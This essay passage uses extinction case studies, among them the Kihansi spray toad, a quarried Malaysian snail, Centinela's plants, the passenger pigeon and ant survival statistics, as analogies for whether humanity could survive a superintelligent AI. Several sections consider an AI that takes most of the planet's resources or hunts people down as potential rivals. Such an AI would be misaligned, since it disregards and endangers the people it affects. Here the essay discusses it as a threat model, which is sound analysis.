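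The Red List does not record any ant species as having gone extinct in modern times. This is weak evidence that ants are hard to destroy, because to show that an ant is extinct, someone must first have described it and then searched thoroughly wherever it might live. Biologists are right to be slow to declare an ant extinct, since the dinosaur ant went unseen for 46 years while still alive. But this caution also means that an ant could have died out decades ago without anyone recording it.

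Many species have probably gone extinct before anyone named them. Marsh and Woinarski write in *Around 9,000 species have already gone extinct in Australia* that the country has at least 300,000 species of invertebrates (animals without backbones, including insects), two-thirds of them unknown to science. Their figure of 9,000 has to be an estimate, because nobody can list species that were never recorded. It covers far more than ants, and nobody can tell from it how many of the lost species were ants.

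Sparse records can also make a species look rarer than it is. *Tetramorium nama*, a South African ant, is known from eight workers that fell into a single trap near the Orange River. *A new species in the Tetramorium solidum-group* calls for wider surveys to find its range. A 2019 survey of a diamond mine also produced 113 specimens of a related ant, *Tetramorium pogonion*, which entomologists had recorded only once before and never in South Africa. *Tetramorium nama* may turn out to be common along the river, as the dinosaur ant was in old mallee. Or it may live only on that stretch of bank, in which case mining could have wiped it out before anyone knew it existed.

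## One species, one project: a toad, a snail and a cleared ridge

Records of ant extinctions are too thin to show whether a single project has ever destroyed a whole ant species, but the evidence is better for some other living things. In Tanzania, a hydroelectric scheme dried out the only place where a small toad lived, and the toad now survives only in captivity. In Malaysia, a quarry removed the only hill where anyone had found a certain snail, which is apparently extinct. In Ecuador, farmers cleared a ridge that botanists believed was the only home of about 90 plant species, but nearly all the species that botanists could identify have turned up elsewhere.

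### A toad in the spray of a waterfall

The Kihansi spray toad is yellowish, 10 to 18 mm long, and bears live young. Scientists discovered it in 1996 in a gorge in the Udzungwa Mountains, where, according to CPSG's *Kihansi Spray Toad*, they could hear its calls above the waterfalls. It lived on ground kept wet by the falls' spray. Mongabay's *Artificial misting system allows vanished toad to be released* (2012) gives the area as two hectares and calls it the smallest known habitat of any vertebrate. *Monitoring the Prevalence and Distribution of Chytrid Fungus* (Mtui, Haule and colleagues, 2026) gives only 4,700 m², less than half a hectare. That is also the combined area of the three wetlands that people later restored, so the original habitat was probably larger.

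In 1999 or 2000, engineers began diverting most of the river to generate electricity, which cut its average flow through the gorge from 16 cubic metres a second to 2. The toads lived downstream of the dam and lost their water, unlike Hawking's imaginary ants, which drown under a reservoir. There had been roughly 17,000 to 20,000 toads. By March 2001 fewer than 2,000 were left, according to Sewell, van Dorp and colleagues (2024), in *Archival mitogenomes identify invasion by the Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis CAPE lineage*.

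The Tanzanian government, whose state power company owns the land around the gorge, then tried to undo the damage. In November 2000, the government and its conservation partners sent about 500 toads to the Bronx and Toledo zoos in the United States, in case the species died out in the gorge. They also installed sprinklers to imitate the spray. By June 2003, with the dam still running, the wild population was back to between 18,000 and just over 20,000.

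Nearly all of those toads died within months. The IUCN declared the species extinct in the wild in 2009, with the only survivors in captivity.

### The dam or the fungus

The dead toads had chytrid fungus, which infects the skin of amphibians and interferes with their breathing and salt balance. It covered more than half the skin of some toads. Researchers later tested 99 preserved toads collected from the gorge between 1996 and 2002 and found no sign of it. Sewell and colleagues sequenced fungal DNA from two toads that had died in 2003 and identified a strain that seems to have spread through southern Africa only recently. They concluded that its arrival caused the final collapse.

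Amphibian Ark, a conservation group, mainly blames the dam, and points out that the sprinklers failed in 2003, around the time of the outbreak. Other amphibians in the mountains carry the same strain without falling ill, and Sewell and colleagues suggest that these animals tolerate it because their surroundings are stable. If so, the damaged habitat may have made the toads more vulnerable.

A later trial suggests that the toads are very vulnerable even in good conditions. In February 2022, researchers put 1,000 captive-bred toads into ten mesh enclosures in the gorge, where sprinklers had by then brought temperature and humidity close to their old levels. They gave the toads in nine of the enclosures extra food for most of the trial, in case they were starving because they could not find prey. After six months 98% were dead, with or without the extra food, and Mtui and colleagues found the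 same strain of fungus in the preserved bodies they tested. The trial makes it more likely that the fungus would have killed the wild population without the dam, but doesn't prove it, because captive-bred toads may be weaker than wild ones.

Sending toads to the United States in effect gave the species, which had lived in only one gorge, a second site, and so protected it against both dangers. The government had moved them because the gorge was drying out, and they were thousands of kilometres away when a fungus killed the others three years later.

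The captive toads bred well and numbered more than 5,000 by 2009. In 2012 the two zoos returned 2,000 to Tanzania. Scientific American's *Once Extinct in the Wild, Kihansi Spray Toad Returns to Tanzania* reported this as the first return of an amphibian that had died out in the wild. The Global Environment Facility, an international fund that helped pay for the work, called the project a success story in *The Kihansi Spray Toad's Journey Back Home* (2015). Conservationists have now released about 24,000 toads, but few have survived or bred. AmphibiaWeb's *Nectophrynoides asperginis* still lists the toad as Extinct in the Wild. In the 2022 trial, two toads born in the enclosures lived long enough to breed, but the youngest generation died, mainly because the project lacked the resources to keep looking after them.

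### A hill turned into cement

*Plectostoma sciaphilum* (*Opisthostoma sciaphilum* in older works) had a shell less than 3 mm high. Biologists knew it only from Bukit Panching, a limestone hill in the Malaysian state of Pahang. Snails of this genus live on the surface of limestone outcrops, many of which are only a few hundred metres across. *Biogeographical patterns of the genus Plectostoma* (Liew, Nurinsiyah and colleagues, 2026) surveys the whole genus and reports that 47 of its 84 species have ranges less than 10 km across. It cites estimates that snails of similar size move about one or two metres a year, so a snail could hardly escape quarrying or cross a plain to another hill.

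Menno Schilthuizen and Reuben Clements, who study these snails, confirmed in 1997 that quarrying had removed three-quarters of the hill. Ten years later they saw on Google Earth that the hill was gone, as they reported in *Tracking Land Snail Extinctions from Space* (2008). A cement company had quarried it for limestone, according to Mongabay's *Cement company may have caused global extinction of 3 snail species* (2016). Water now covers what is left of the site.

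The Red List was slower to record the loss, and a 2009 assessment still classed the snail as Critically Endangered. Liew, Vermeulen and colleagues (2014) called it extinct in *A cybertaxonomic revision of the micro-landsnail genus Plectostoma*. It is now listed as Extinct, according to Recently Extinct Species' *Plectostoma sciaphilum*.

The snail is probably extinct, though this is less certain than the destruction of the hill. Biologists have searched many of Malaysia's limestone hills for snails, including 52 on the Malay Peninsula in 2018 and 2019, and the hills have clear edges. Someone could still find this snail on another hill, as people found the dinosaur ant hundreds of kilometres from Poochera.

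A close relative, *Plectostoma senex*, also lived on Bukit Panching and lost that hill to the same quarry, but it survived on another hill, Bukit Charas. Two intensive surveys there in 2010 and 2011 found fewer than 50 living snails, on wet stalagmites near a cave, according to *Plectostoma senex (van Benthem Jutting, 1952)*.

The company could probably have saved *Plectostoma sciaphilum* without giving up the whole quarry. In *Newly discovered snails at risk of extinction* (Mongabay, 2014), Schilthuizen said that such species can often survive on half a hill if the quarried part can regenerate. The researchers wanted limits on cement companies buying entire hills. Biologists knew what was happening while a quarter of Panching was still standing, but they did not control the quarry. Publicity does not necessarily help either. *Going, going… narrowly endemic snails in Malaysia at imminent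 risk of extinction* reports that taxonomists named another Malaysian snail *Charopa lafargei* after Lafarge, the cement company quarrying the only hill where it had been found.

### The plants of Centinela

Centinela is a foggy ridge of about 40 km² in the Andean foothills of western Ecuador. A lowland valley separates it from the main mountains. The botanists Calaway Dodson and Alwyn Gentry spent years cataloguing its plants, many of them new to science. In 1991 they reported that 90 species grew only on the ridge, that farmers had cleared its last forests, and that these plants were probably extinct. The ant biologist E. O. Wilson then coined the term "Centinelan extinction" for the sudden loss of species that live in only one place.

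Dodson and Gentry never published a full list of the 90. In *Refuting the hypothesis of Centinelan extinction at its place of origin*, White, Pitman and colleagues (2024) reconstructed one from Dodson and Gentry's 1983 typewritten checklist of 1,103 plants. They picked out 140 plants that the two botanists might have counted as endemic, and specialists could identify 98 of them to species. White and colleagues then searched museum collections, databases and published work for records from other places, and went to look for some of the plants.

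They found that people had collected 97 of the 98 away from the ridge. The exception is a tiny orchid, *Bifrenaria integrilabia*, which may also turn up elsewhere. In 2021, the team searched nearby forest for four species that nobody had recorded outside Centinela, and found two within an hour. One was *Gasteranthus extinctus*, a herb named for its supposed extinction.

The result is strong, but "99% found elsewhere" applies only to the plants that specialists could identify. Another 42 remain unidentified, so nobody can tell whether they grow elsewhere, though White and colleagues expect that they do. If none did, the share found elsewhere would be 97 out of 140, or about 69%. "Elsewhere" can also mean nearby, since *Gasteranthus extinctus* is still known only from the roughly 500 km² around the ridge.

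The farmers had not cleared everything, either. Satellite images and visits to the ridge showed at least 19 patches of forest, each covering 8 to 144 hectares, and thousands of mature trees standing in pastures, ravines and fence rows. Kenneth Feeley, one of the researchers, told the University of Miami (2024) that some of the plants had survived in these patches and others grew far from Centinela. Hardly anyone had checked, because botanists who believed the forest was gone stayed away for 25 years.

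Some of these plants may still die out. The clearing has left populations too small to last, but the remaining plants can take decades to die. Ecologists call these delayed losses an extinction debt. White and colleagues expect many rare species on the ridge to disappear unless people protect them.

### Why a range can look too small

The known range of a species covers only the places where someone has recorded it. If botanists search one ridge hard and barely visit the others, many widespread plants will seem to live only on that ridge.

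Suppose a rare plant grows on Centinela and ten other ridges, and each collecting trip to a ridge has a 5% chance of recording it there. After 60 trips to Centinela, the chance that someone has found it there is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. If each of the other ridges has had only one trip, the chance that all ten trips missed it is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 57% chance that the plant will seem endemic to Centinela. With ten trips to each of the other ridges, the chance of missing it on all of them falls to 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.6%.

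This is roughly what happened at Centinela. As botanists made hundreds of thousands of collections across north-western South America, the number of plants known only from the ridge fell quickly. By 1991, when Dodson and Gentry published their claim, that number was already close to zero. But the evidence was scattered among museums in several countries, and nobody could see the pattern until the museums had digitised their records and researchers had combined them.

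Names also caused confusion, because one species can look like two with small ranges if botanists in two countries describe it under different names. Of the 98 plants, 61 had at least one duplicate name, and 47 belonged to species already described. Mongabay's *Extinction or just unseen* (2026) notes that in forests like these, people often treat what nobody has recorded as if it did not exist.

Poor sampling can also lower a count of extinctions, because a species may disappear before anyone finds it. Centinela is therefore a reason to doubt that a small known range is a species' whole range, but not to assume that every rare species has an undiscovered population. White and colleagues think reports of Centinelan extinction from real islands are more likely to prove correct. A limestone hill on a plain is much like an island to a snail 3 mm high, whereas birds and other animals carry the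 seeds of most of the Centinela plants.

### What could protect people

The Centinela plants survived because the clearing covered only part of their range. The farmers did not have to know or care about them. Some people could survive a wholly indifferent AI in the same way, provided it left them enough usable land, air and water. Its goals or its abilities might limit how much it took.

Humanity already has a very wide range, but we know roughly where people live, so unlike the plants it has no large undiscovered populations that might turn out to have survived. A wide range also helps only if the project stops before it covers all of it. The snail lived on the rock that the company wanted, and the quarry left nothing of Panching. If an AI wanted land, energy and raw materials in general, people would be in much the same position as the snail, although the AI would have to take far more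 than one hill.

The toad's rescue required much more of the people who had caused the harm. They had to notice the decline, care about it, and act while there were still toads to save. An AI would hardly overlook humanity, and people, unlike toads, can explain what is happening to them and ask it to stop. It is much less certain that the AI would care. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it probably would not care even slightly. The rescue at Kihansi does not refute their argument, because the rescuers were human and many people already valued rare animals.

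The rescue does show that a species can be saved with little concern for it. The government kept running most of the river through the dam's turbines, paid for sprinklers, and sent 500 toads abroad. An AI that cared about humans that much might keep a small population somewhere it did not need and use the rest of the planet for other things. Humanity would escape extinction, but most people would lose everything, and the survivors would depend on the AI's continued goodwill.

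Such an AI would also have to understand what people need, and act early. Sprinklers replaced the water but did not keep out the fungus. By 2008, it was too late for the cement company to save the snail.

Others can also come to the rescue, besides the party that causes the harm. Zoos on another continent kept the toads alive, and other people or other AIs could help humans if they still had enough power. People could also prepare refuges for themselves, but a refuge needs to be beyond the reach of the danger. Even the captive toads were at risk in 2013, when another strain of the fungus got into the breeding centre at Kihansi. The toads there survived because their keepers quickly contained it.

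## One abundant species: the passenger pigeon and the value of a wide range

Unlike the toad and the snail, humanity doesn't live in a single place, so a better match might be a common species that lives across a whole continent. Builders flood, dig up and pave over parts of such a species' habitat every day without endangering it. Common species tend to last longer than rare ones, but in the nineteenth century people wiped out the passenger pigeon, which may have been the most numerous bird in the world. The steepest part of its decline took only about 20 years.

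### An ant that does well in cities

The black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, which survived the flood in Jena, lives across most of Europe and in parts of Asia. It prefers open ground and nests in fields, lawns and flower beds and under paving stones. *Lasius platythorax*, a close relative that entomologists long mistook for the same species, lives in woodland instead. A black garden ant colony has one queen and usually 4,000 to 7,000 workers. On warm summer days, colonies all over a town hold their mating flights at about the same time, so new queens soon settle any bare patch of ground.

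Clearing a wood for a housing estate may leave more black garden ants in the area than before, because the estate has lawns and pavements. Even a reservoir the size of Lake Volta in Ghana, the largest in the world by area, would flood less than 0.1% of Europe. To threaten the species, a project would have to reach nearly all of Europe and much of Asia, and make even gardens and pavements uninhabitable for the ants.

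The ant therefore has two advantages, its wide range and its tolerance of very different conditions. The fossil record gives some idea of how much each one helps.

### What a wide range is worth

People have observed too few extinctions to measure how much a wide range helps, but the fossil record contains thousands. Palaeontologists mostly study shellfish and other seabed animals, which fossilise well, and they usually count genera rather than species, because a specialist can often identify a shell's genus but not its species.

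Payne and Finnegan (2007), in *The effect of geographic range on extinction risk*, analysed seabed invertebrates spanning about 500 million years. They used logistic regression, a statistical method, to estimate how a genus's odds of survival changed with the size of its range. For most of that time, widespread genera were more likely to survive. The advantage was smaller in mass extinctions, the rare periods when a large share of all living things died out.

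*Extinction and the Spatial Dynamics of Biodiversity*, by the palaeontologist David Jablonski, reports that in ordinary times mollusc genera with many widespread species lasted a median of 130 million years, compared with 32 million for genera with only a few localised species. Part of that gap comes from the number of species, so it overstates the effect of range alone. Hardly any of the most widespread genera went extinct in ordinary times.

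They did much worse in the mass extinction 66 million years ago, when an asteroid hit the Earth and the large dinosaurs died out. A wide range was still a large advantage, but it didn't make a genus safe. Jablonski looked at 289 genera of bivalves (clams, mussels and their relatives) and counted how many of the world's 16 marine provinces each one lived in. Of the genera found in only one or two provinces, 70% died out, compared with 20% of those found in eight or more.

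Most other advantages did little for a genus when the asteroid struck. *Mass extinctions and macroevolution* (Jablonski, 2005) lists several of these that help in ordinary times, or that biologists expect to help: being abundant locally, having many species, and having a particular body size, diet or way of reproducing. For example, bivalves that burrow, such as cockles, had outlasted those that live on the surface, such as scallops, for 140 million years, but the two groups died out at about the same rate in the mass extinction.

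Only the range of a whole genus predicted whether it would survive, not the ranges of its individual species. A genus can be widespread because one species lives everywhere or because it has many local species in different places. The human genus, *Homo*, is now widespread in the first way. Jablonski's data suggest that both kinds of genus survived equally well, but he thinks this needs more study, and the human case depends on it.

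Newer work gives more reason to doubt that a wide range helps in a catastrophe. Monarrez, Heim and Payne (2023), in *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*, studied 6,562 genera in five classes of seabed animals. In ordinary times, a narrow range greatly increased the risk of extinction in all five. In the five largest mass extinctions, the effect was weaker in bivalves and snails, and was not statistically significant in trilobites or in either class of brachiopods (shellfish that look rather like clams). But the effect may have been present in those last three classes and too hard to detect, because the best-fitting statistical model for each gave range the same effect in mass extinctions as in ordinary times.

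*Selectivity of mass extinctions* (Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a wide range could protect a group. Some of its members may live outside the area of a regional disaster, or the group may be widespread because it can tolerate many conditions, which would also help it survive a global change. *Regional Environmental Breadth Predicts Geographic Range and Longevity in Fossil Marine Genera* (Heim and Peters, 2011) reports evidence for the second explanation, since genera that lived in a greater variety of environments within a region also tended to spread further and last longer. In several mass extinctions, survival seems to have depended partly on whether an animal's body could cope with sudden changes in heat, oxygen and acidity.

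The size of the range a group has left also matters. Straube, Steinbauer and colleagues (2026), in *The Extinction Risk–Range Change Relationship*, followed 1,215 marine genera over the past 23 million years and found that those that had lost more of their range were more likely to die out. But when they compared genera with ranges of the same size, past losses made little consistent difference. So if a project took half the black garden ant's range, the species would probably still be much safer than a snail that had never lived on more than one hill.

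All this supports the view that humanity is safer from ordinary natural hazards than a narrow-range species is, but it is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The time steps in these studies are often millions of years long, so a genus that vanished in 50 years looks the same as one that dwindled for a million. And for nearly all of that time, no animal could deliberately change a whole continent within a few decades, as humans could when the passenger pigeon died out.

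### From billions to none

The passenger pigeon lived in the forests of eastern North America and bred mainly around the Great Lakes. It numbered between 3 and 5 billion before its decline. It ate acorns, beechnuts and chestnuts, which are plentiful in different places each year, so huge flocks flew long distances to find them. In spring the birds nested in enormous colonies. The ornithologist A. W. Schorger, who wrote the standard history of the species, estimated that one nesting in Wisconsin in 1871 covered about 2,200 km² and held 136 million adults.

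People had hunted the pigeons for thousands of years, but they could eat or sell only so many birds near where they caught them. The telegraph and the railway removed that limit. News of a nesting went out by telegraph, and professional hunters arrived by train with guns and nets. They killed adults, took the fat young birds from the nests, and sent barrels of pigeons by rail to cities, where they were cheap meat. According to a much-repeated figure, hunters at a nesting near Petoskey, Michigan, in 1878 killed 50,000 birds a day for nearly five months, or more than 7 million.

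Farmers and loggers were clearing the forest at the same time, which left fewer places with enough nuts to feed a large nesting. The pigeon declined slowly from about 1800 to 1870 and then very quickly until 1890. The last confirmed wild bird was shot in Indiana in 1902. The last passenger pigeon, a captive female called Martha, died at the Cincinnati Zoo on 1 September 1914, aged about 29.

Seven million is a tiny share of 3 billion, but hunters did not need to shoot every bird to finish off the species, because they also disrupted its breeding. A pair usually laid a single egg, and hunters who raided a nesting killed the young or drove the parents away. Suppose a quarter of the adults died each year, from all causes, and no young birds replaced them. After 20 years, a population of 3 billion would have shrunk to fewer than 10 million. At that rate, a population a thousand times larger would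 have lasted only 24 years longer. The real decline was messier, because some nestings succeeded, but the example shows that a large population gives a species little protection when breeding fails.

### Was the pigeon already unstable?

Some biologists have suspected that the species was fragile before the hunters came. Chih-Ming Hung and colleagues (2014) sequenced DNA from museum specimens and found much less genetic variation than they would expect in a bird with billions of members. They calculated an effective population size of only a few hundred thousand. They proposed that pigeon numbers had repeatedly soared and crashed, probably with the food supply. As in the ten-generation example for Fiji's ants, a few bad generations can pull the effective size far below the usual number of breeders. If they were right, the billions that settlers saw may have been a temporary peak, and the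 hunting may have coincided with a natural decline.

Murray, Soares and colleagues (2017) disagreed in *Natural selection shaped the rise and fall of passenger pigeon genomic diversity*. They compared the passenger pigeon with its closest living relative, the band-tailed pigeon, whose population is about a thousandth as large. If genetic variation rose in proportion to population size, the passenger pigeon should have had about a thousand times as much, but it had only twice as much. Two copies of its DNA differed at about 0.8% of positions, compared with 0.4% in the band-tailed pigeon.

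Natural selection can produce this result without crashes. When a useful mutation spreads through a species, the DNA next to it spreads too, replacing the variants that other birds carried there. Recombination, which shuffles DNA between paired chromosomes when an animal makes eggs or sperm, limits how much neighbouring DNA spreads with the mutation. So selection should remove the most variation where recombination is rare, which in birds is near the middle of the large chromosomes. Murray and colleagues found this pattern in the passenger pigeon and hardly any trace of it in the band-tailed pigeon. The effect should be stronger in a very large population, because more useful mutations arise and chance interferes less with their spread.

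This is good evidence that genetic variation is a poor guide to how many passenger pigeons there were. The evidence that their numbers were steady is weaker. Murray and colleagues estimated from the mitochondrial DNA of 41 birds that the effective population size had been stable for 20,000 years at around 13 million, though it could have been from 2 to 58 million. Birds inherit mitochondrial DNA from their mothers in one piece, so selection on any part of it can remove variation from the whole. Murray and colleagues therefore weakened the main argument for natural crashes but did not prove that there were none.

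They suggested instead that the pigeon had adapted to living in huge numbers and could not cope in small ones. They identified 32 genes that selection seemed to have changed, including some involved in immunity and stress, which would make sense in a bird that lived in crowds. But the genes do not show that small flocks were bound to fail, an idea based mainly on how the birds behaved.

### Why its numbers did not protect it

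The passenger pigeon's range covered much of a continent, but in spring a large part of the species could be in a few forests. Under the IUCN's definition of a location, the black garden ant species has a vast number of locations if the threat is a builder. The passenger pigeon had far fewer during nesting if the threat was a trainload of hunters, because a hundred million birds might be in the same wood.

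The birds also mixed freely across their range. Murray and colleagues found that pigeons from the same area were no more closely related in their mitochondrial DNA than pigeons from far apart. Mixing usually helps a species by making recolonisation easier, but here it meant that no separate population stayed behind while hunters followed the rest. The railway then connected all the big nestings to the same city markets, so people hundreds of kilometres away could pay for the killing.

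As the flocks shrank, the birds lost the benefits of living in them. *Novel evolutionary dynamics of small populations in breast cancer*, which uses the pigeon to illustrate how small populations collapse, describes how large flocks had protected the birds from predators and helped them find food and nesting sites. A hawk can eat only so many pigeons, so each bird was at greater risk in a flock of fifty than in a flock of a million. Some captive pairs raised young, which suggests that the birds could breed without a large flock if someone fed and guarded them.

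Probably no other species depends on company in the same way to maintain huge flocks, according to *The ecological significance of extremely large flocks of birds*. But an abundant, widespread species can die out even without this weakness. The great auk, a large flightless seabird, lived across the North Atlantic until people killed it for meat, eggs and feathers. *Demographic reconstruction from ancient DNA supports rapid extinction of the great auk* found no sign that it was in danger before intensive hunting began in the early sixteenth century, and calculated that hunting alone could have wiped it out. The auk had to breed ashore on a limited number of islands, where people could easily catch it.

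Even without hunters, abundance alone seems to do little to prevent extinction. *Long-term differences in extinction risk among the seven forms of rarity* examined marine fossils from the past 500 million years and found that geographic range mattered most, then the variety of habitats a genus lived in, while local abundance had little effect. The range of places where people live is therefore probably a better reason for confidence in humanity's survival than the billions of people alive today.

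### Hunted, or in the way

Humanity does not share the pigeon's most obvious weakness, because people can have children in a remote village and find food without a hundred million neighbours. But people are closely connected, as the pigeons were, and one economy now reaches almost all of them. A danger that travelled through that economy could reach most people without covering the Earth's surface the way a reservoir covers land.

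The pigeon is still a poor match for Hawking's ants, because people killed it on purpose. The hunters bore the birds no malice, but they wanted them and followed the flocks when they moved. A wide range may be almost useless against someone who follows the survivors, but Hawking's engineer has no reason to look for ants outside the valley.

The pigeon is most relevant to an AI with a reason to seek people out. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would have such a reason, because humans who could build it could also build a rival. An AI that neither wanted anything from people nor saw them as a threat would be more like the engineer.

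Even then, it could endanger everyone without using a very large area, if that area included something everyone depended on. The forest clearing harmed pigeons this way, though biologists disagree about how much of the decline it explains. The Rocky Mountain locust is probably a clearer case, since it swarmed over much of western North America and seems to have died out because farmers ploughed up the few river valleys where it bred.

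## The whole ant family: what its survival shows

In January 2023, Grace's *We don't trade with ants* set off a long discussion on LessWrong, a forum whose members often debate the risks of AI. The commenter jmh said that ants were doing fine and that human civilisation had hardly threatened their existence. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied that nobody knew whether this was true. Branwen added that many insect species had already died out, and that Schultheiss, who helped estimate the world's ant population, had admitted having no idea whether it was falling.

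jmh then cited ChatGPT's estimates that perhaps 500 to 5,000 species go extinct each year and 10,000 to 20,000 new ones appear. But the second figure counts species that scientists discover, nearly all of which existed long before, so they don't offset the extinctions. Branwen objected that even if new or thriving species replaced the lost ones, this would not help a species that had died out. People would gain nothing from an AI that replaced them with cockroaches or dogs, even if it kept the total mass of living things steady.

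In return, jmh asked why humans would be the species that goes extinct. It's a good question, but the ant family's survival is little help in answering it. A family of 14,000 species would almost certainly survive even if people had been deadly to nearly all of them.

### How a family outlives its species

Suppose there are N species of ant, and each has the same probability p of dying out over some period, independently of the others. Two particular species both die out with probability p × p, and all N die out with probability p<sup>N</sup>, so at least one survives with probability 1 − p<sup>N</sup>.

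Now let N be 14,000 and p be 0.999, so that each species has a one in a thousand chance of surviving. The probability that they all die out is about 0.0000008, so the family's chance of surviving is about 0.9999992. On average, 14 species would be left, and it would still be true that ants exist.

| Risk to each species | Average number of survivors | Chance that the family survives |
|---|---|---|
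| 0.1% | 13,986 | Practically 100% |
| 50% | 7,000 | Practically 100% |
| 99% | 140 | Practically 100% |
| 99.9% | 14 | 99.99992% |
| 99.99% | 1.4 | 75% |
| 99.999% | 0.14 | 13% |

The family's chance of survival falls to a half only when the risk to each species reaches about 99.995%.

Real species face very different risks. The chance of losing them all is the product of their separate risks, and one safe species keeps that product small. If the black garden ant had a 1% risk of extinction, the family would have at least a 99% chance of surviving, even if every other species were certain to die out. The family's survival depends mostly on its hardiest members, so we can learn almost nothing from it about the dinosaur ant or the ants of Fiji.

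### What someone should learn from it

Bayes' rule determines how much an observation should change someone's mind. The new odds between two hypotheses are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probabilities under the two hypotheses. An observation that was about equally likely under both barely changes the odds.

If someone thinks human activity is equally likely to pose a 0.1% or a 99.9% extinction risk to each ant species, learning that the ant family has survived should raise their confidence in the low risk from 50% to 50.00002%. Survival was practically certain if the risk was low and had a probability of 0.9999992 if the risk was high, so it was about 1.0000008 times as likely under the low risk.

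Picking one species at random before the building began, and finding it alive at the end, would be far more informative. That outcome has a probability of 0.999 if the risk is low and 0.001 if it is high, so it would shift even odds to 999 to 1 in favor of low risk. The species has to be picked beforehand, because someone who picks an ant walking across the patio today is bound to pick a survivor.

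Families do sometimes die out. Wiens and Saban (2025) found in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated* that 10 families and two orders (groups of related families) had disappeared in the past 500 years, all of them mammals or birds. Some families have only one species. Woinarski, Braby and colleagues (2024) report in *This is the way the world ends* that the thylacine, a striped marsupial predator, was the only recent member of its family, so the family had the same chance of survival as the species.

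Humanity is also one species. The formula would apply to separate groups of people only to the extent that they faced separate dangers.

### A cause that could kill them all

Ant species share risks. A farmer who clears a patch of forest may destroy the nests of dozens of species, and a warmer climate affects all of them to some degree. Parasitic ants that live only in the nests of one other species would die out with their hosts.

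Suppose the 14,000 species fell into 50 groups, and the members of each group always lived or died together. If each group had a 99.9% risk of dying out, the chance that at least one survived would be only about 5%. The family's survival would then favour the 0.1% figure over the 99.9% figure by about 20 to 1. The more closely correlated the species' fates are, the stronger this evidence becomes. In the extreme case, where a single common cause would kill either every ant species or none, the family's survival would be as informative as the survival of one species chosen in advance.

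Such a cause would have to reach ants in deserts, in rainforest canopies and under city pavements. The survival of ants shows that humans have not made the whole land surface unliveable for them.

Humans have ploughed, grazed or built on a large part of the land, and ants still live on most of it. This shows that a species with great power over its surroundings need not sterilise the planet. An AI with roughly human power and human needs might also leave people room to live, but the superintelligence that people warn about would have far more power and quite different needs.

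The record is also short, because people have had heavy industry for only about 250 years. Even if the risk of people making all land unliveable for ants had been 20% per century, there would have been a 57% chance of it not happening by now. Human power has grown throughout that time, so the risk in 1800 is a poor guide to the risk now. If people had made all land unliveable for ants, they would probably have died too, and nobody would be alive to discuss it. Philosophers disagree about how much this should weaken the evidence.

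### The share of species lost

To estimate how dangerous humans are to an ant species, we need to know what share of species have died out. If each species had a 0.1% risk, about 14 of the 14,000 would be gone. At a 10% risk, about 1,400 would be gone, and at 99.9%, all but about 14. We could easily tell these possibilities apart by comparing a complete list of the ant species alive before people began to farm and build with those alive today.

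Nobody has such a list. The nearest thing is the absence of any recorded ant extinction, and statisticians have a shortcut for interpreting a count of zero, called the rule of three. If each of n species has a probability p of dying out, the chance of seeing no losses is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Statisticians usually take the highest risk that fits the evidence reasonably well to be the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small values of p, (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> is close to e<sup>−pn</sup>, and e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n.

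With n = 14,000, the upper bound is 0.02%, which would mean that people have wiped out at most about three named ant species. With n = 140, roughly the number of ant species on the Red List, the bound is 2.1%, which is compatible with 300 lost species. Neither bound is reliable, and they differ by a factor of about 100.

The rule of three applies only to species that somebody has watched. Entomologists have named some 14,000 ant species but have not checked on most of them since. *Ecological science and tomorrow's world* gives an estimate that roughly 40% of beetle species are known from only one site, some of them from a single specimen. The same is true of many ants. If one of these species died out in 1950, catalogues would still list it as living, and the calculation would count it as a survivor. *Insights into Ant Phylogeny from Mitogenomic Sampling Across All Extant Subfamilies* also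 suggests that the named species may be only a third of the total. The unnamed ones probably tend to be rarer and to live in smaller areas, which is partly why nobody has found them.

The smaller sample has different faults. The Red List over-represents ants that specialists were already worried about, so it should contain more than its share of losses, and the bound may be too high for ants in general. But assessed species aren't necessarily monitored regularly, so some of the 140 may already be extinct. In that case, the count of zero is wrong and the bound may be too low. Many of the 140 also share hosts or habitats, so they aren't 140 independent tests.

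Like the museum specimens from Fiji, both samples also leave out any ant that died out before somebody could collect it.

### Insects that people have watched more closely

Woinarski and colleagues cite two better samples. A worldwide review of 1,500 randomly chosen dragonfly and damselfly species found no extinctions, and there are no known extinctions among the 218 butterfly species endemic to Australia. The rule of three gives upper bounds of 0.2% for the dragonflies and damselflies and 1.4% for the butterflies. These are much more believable than the figures for ants, because people notice dragonflies and butterflies and have kept good records of them. But these insects fly well and can move when a pond or meadow disappears, so an ant species whose queens walk might do worse.

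Animals that can't travel far have done much worse. Estimates of the share of the world's land snail species that have gone extinct range from 7% to 17%, and one estimate for mites is 15%. On Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean, nobody has reported 49 of the 200 known endemic invertebrates for at least a century. These include a flea and a tick that lived only on a local rat, which died out in about 1902. No authority formally lists any of the 49 as extinct.

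*Deforestation and apparent extinctions of endemic forest beetles in Madagascar* reports that authorities had classed only 0.07% of described insects as globally extinct or threatened, compared with 24% of mammals, and attributes the difference to a lack of knowledge. The gap is much smaller in countries where insects are well studied. In Finland, 12.1% of beetle species are nationally extinct or threatened, compared with 17% of mammals. In Singapore, where naturalists have kept records since 1819, 38% of butterfly species have disappeared, slightly more than the 34% of birds. Most of these butterfly losses are local, since many of the same species live elsewhere in Asia, but they suggest that insects survive forest clearance no better than birds do. In Madagascar, extensive sampling between 2002 and 2006 found only 54% of the described species in a group of about 60 forest dung beetle species.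 Some of the missing species may be extinct and others just hard to find.

### Estimates of the extinctions nobody recorded

Biologists have to multiply two uncertain numbers to estimate how many species have been lost in total. Woinarski and colleagues did this for Australia, and their calculation is the basis for the figure of 9,000 lost species that Marsh and Woinarski reported. Woinarski's team started with five estimates of how many non-marine invertebrate species are found only in Australia, which gave a plausible range from about 172,000 to 1.8 million. They then estimated the share lost since Europeans colonised the country in 1788, using either the average for Australian plants and vertebrates (1.07%) or the share of invertebrates worldwide that the IUCN lists as extinct.

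They combined these by drawing random values from each range many times. This gave an estimate of 9,111 extinctions, compared with an official count of 10. The plausible bounds were 1,465 and 56,828, the upper nearly 40 times the lower.

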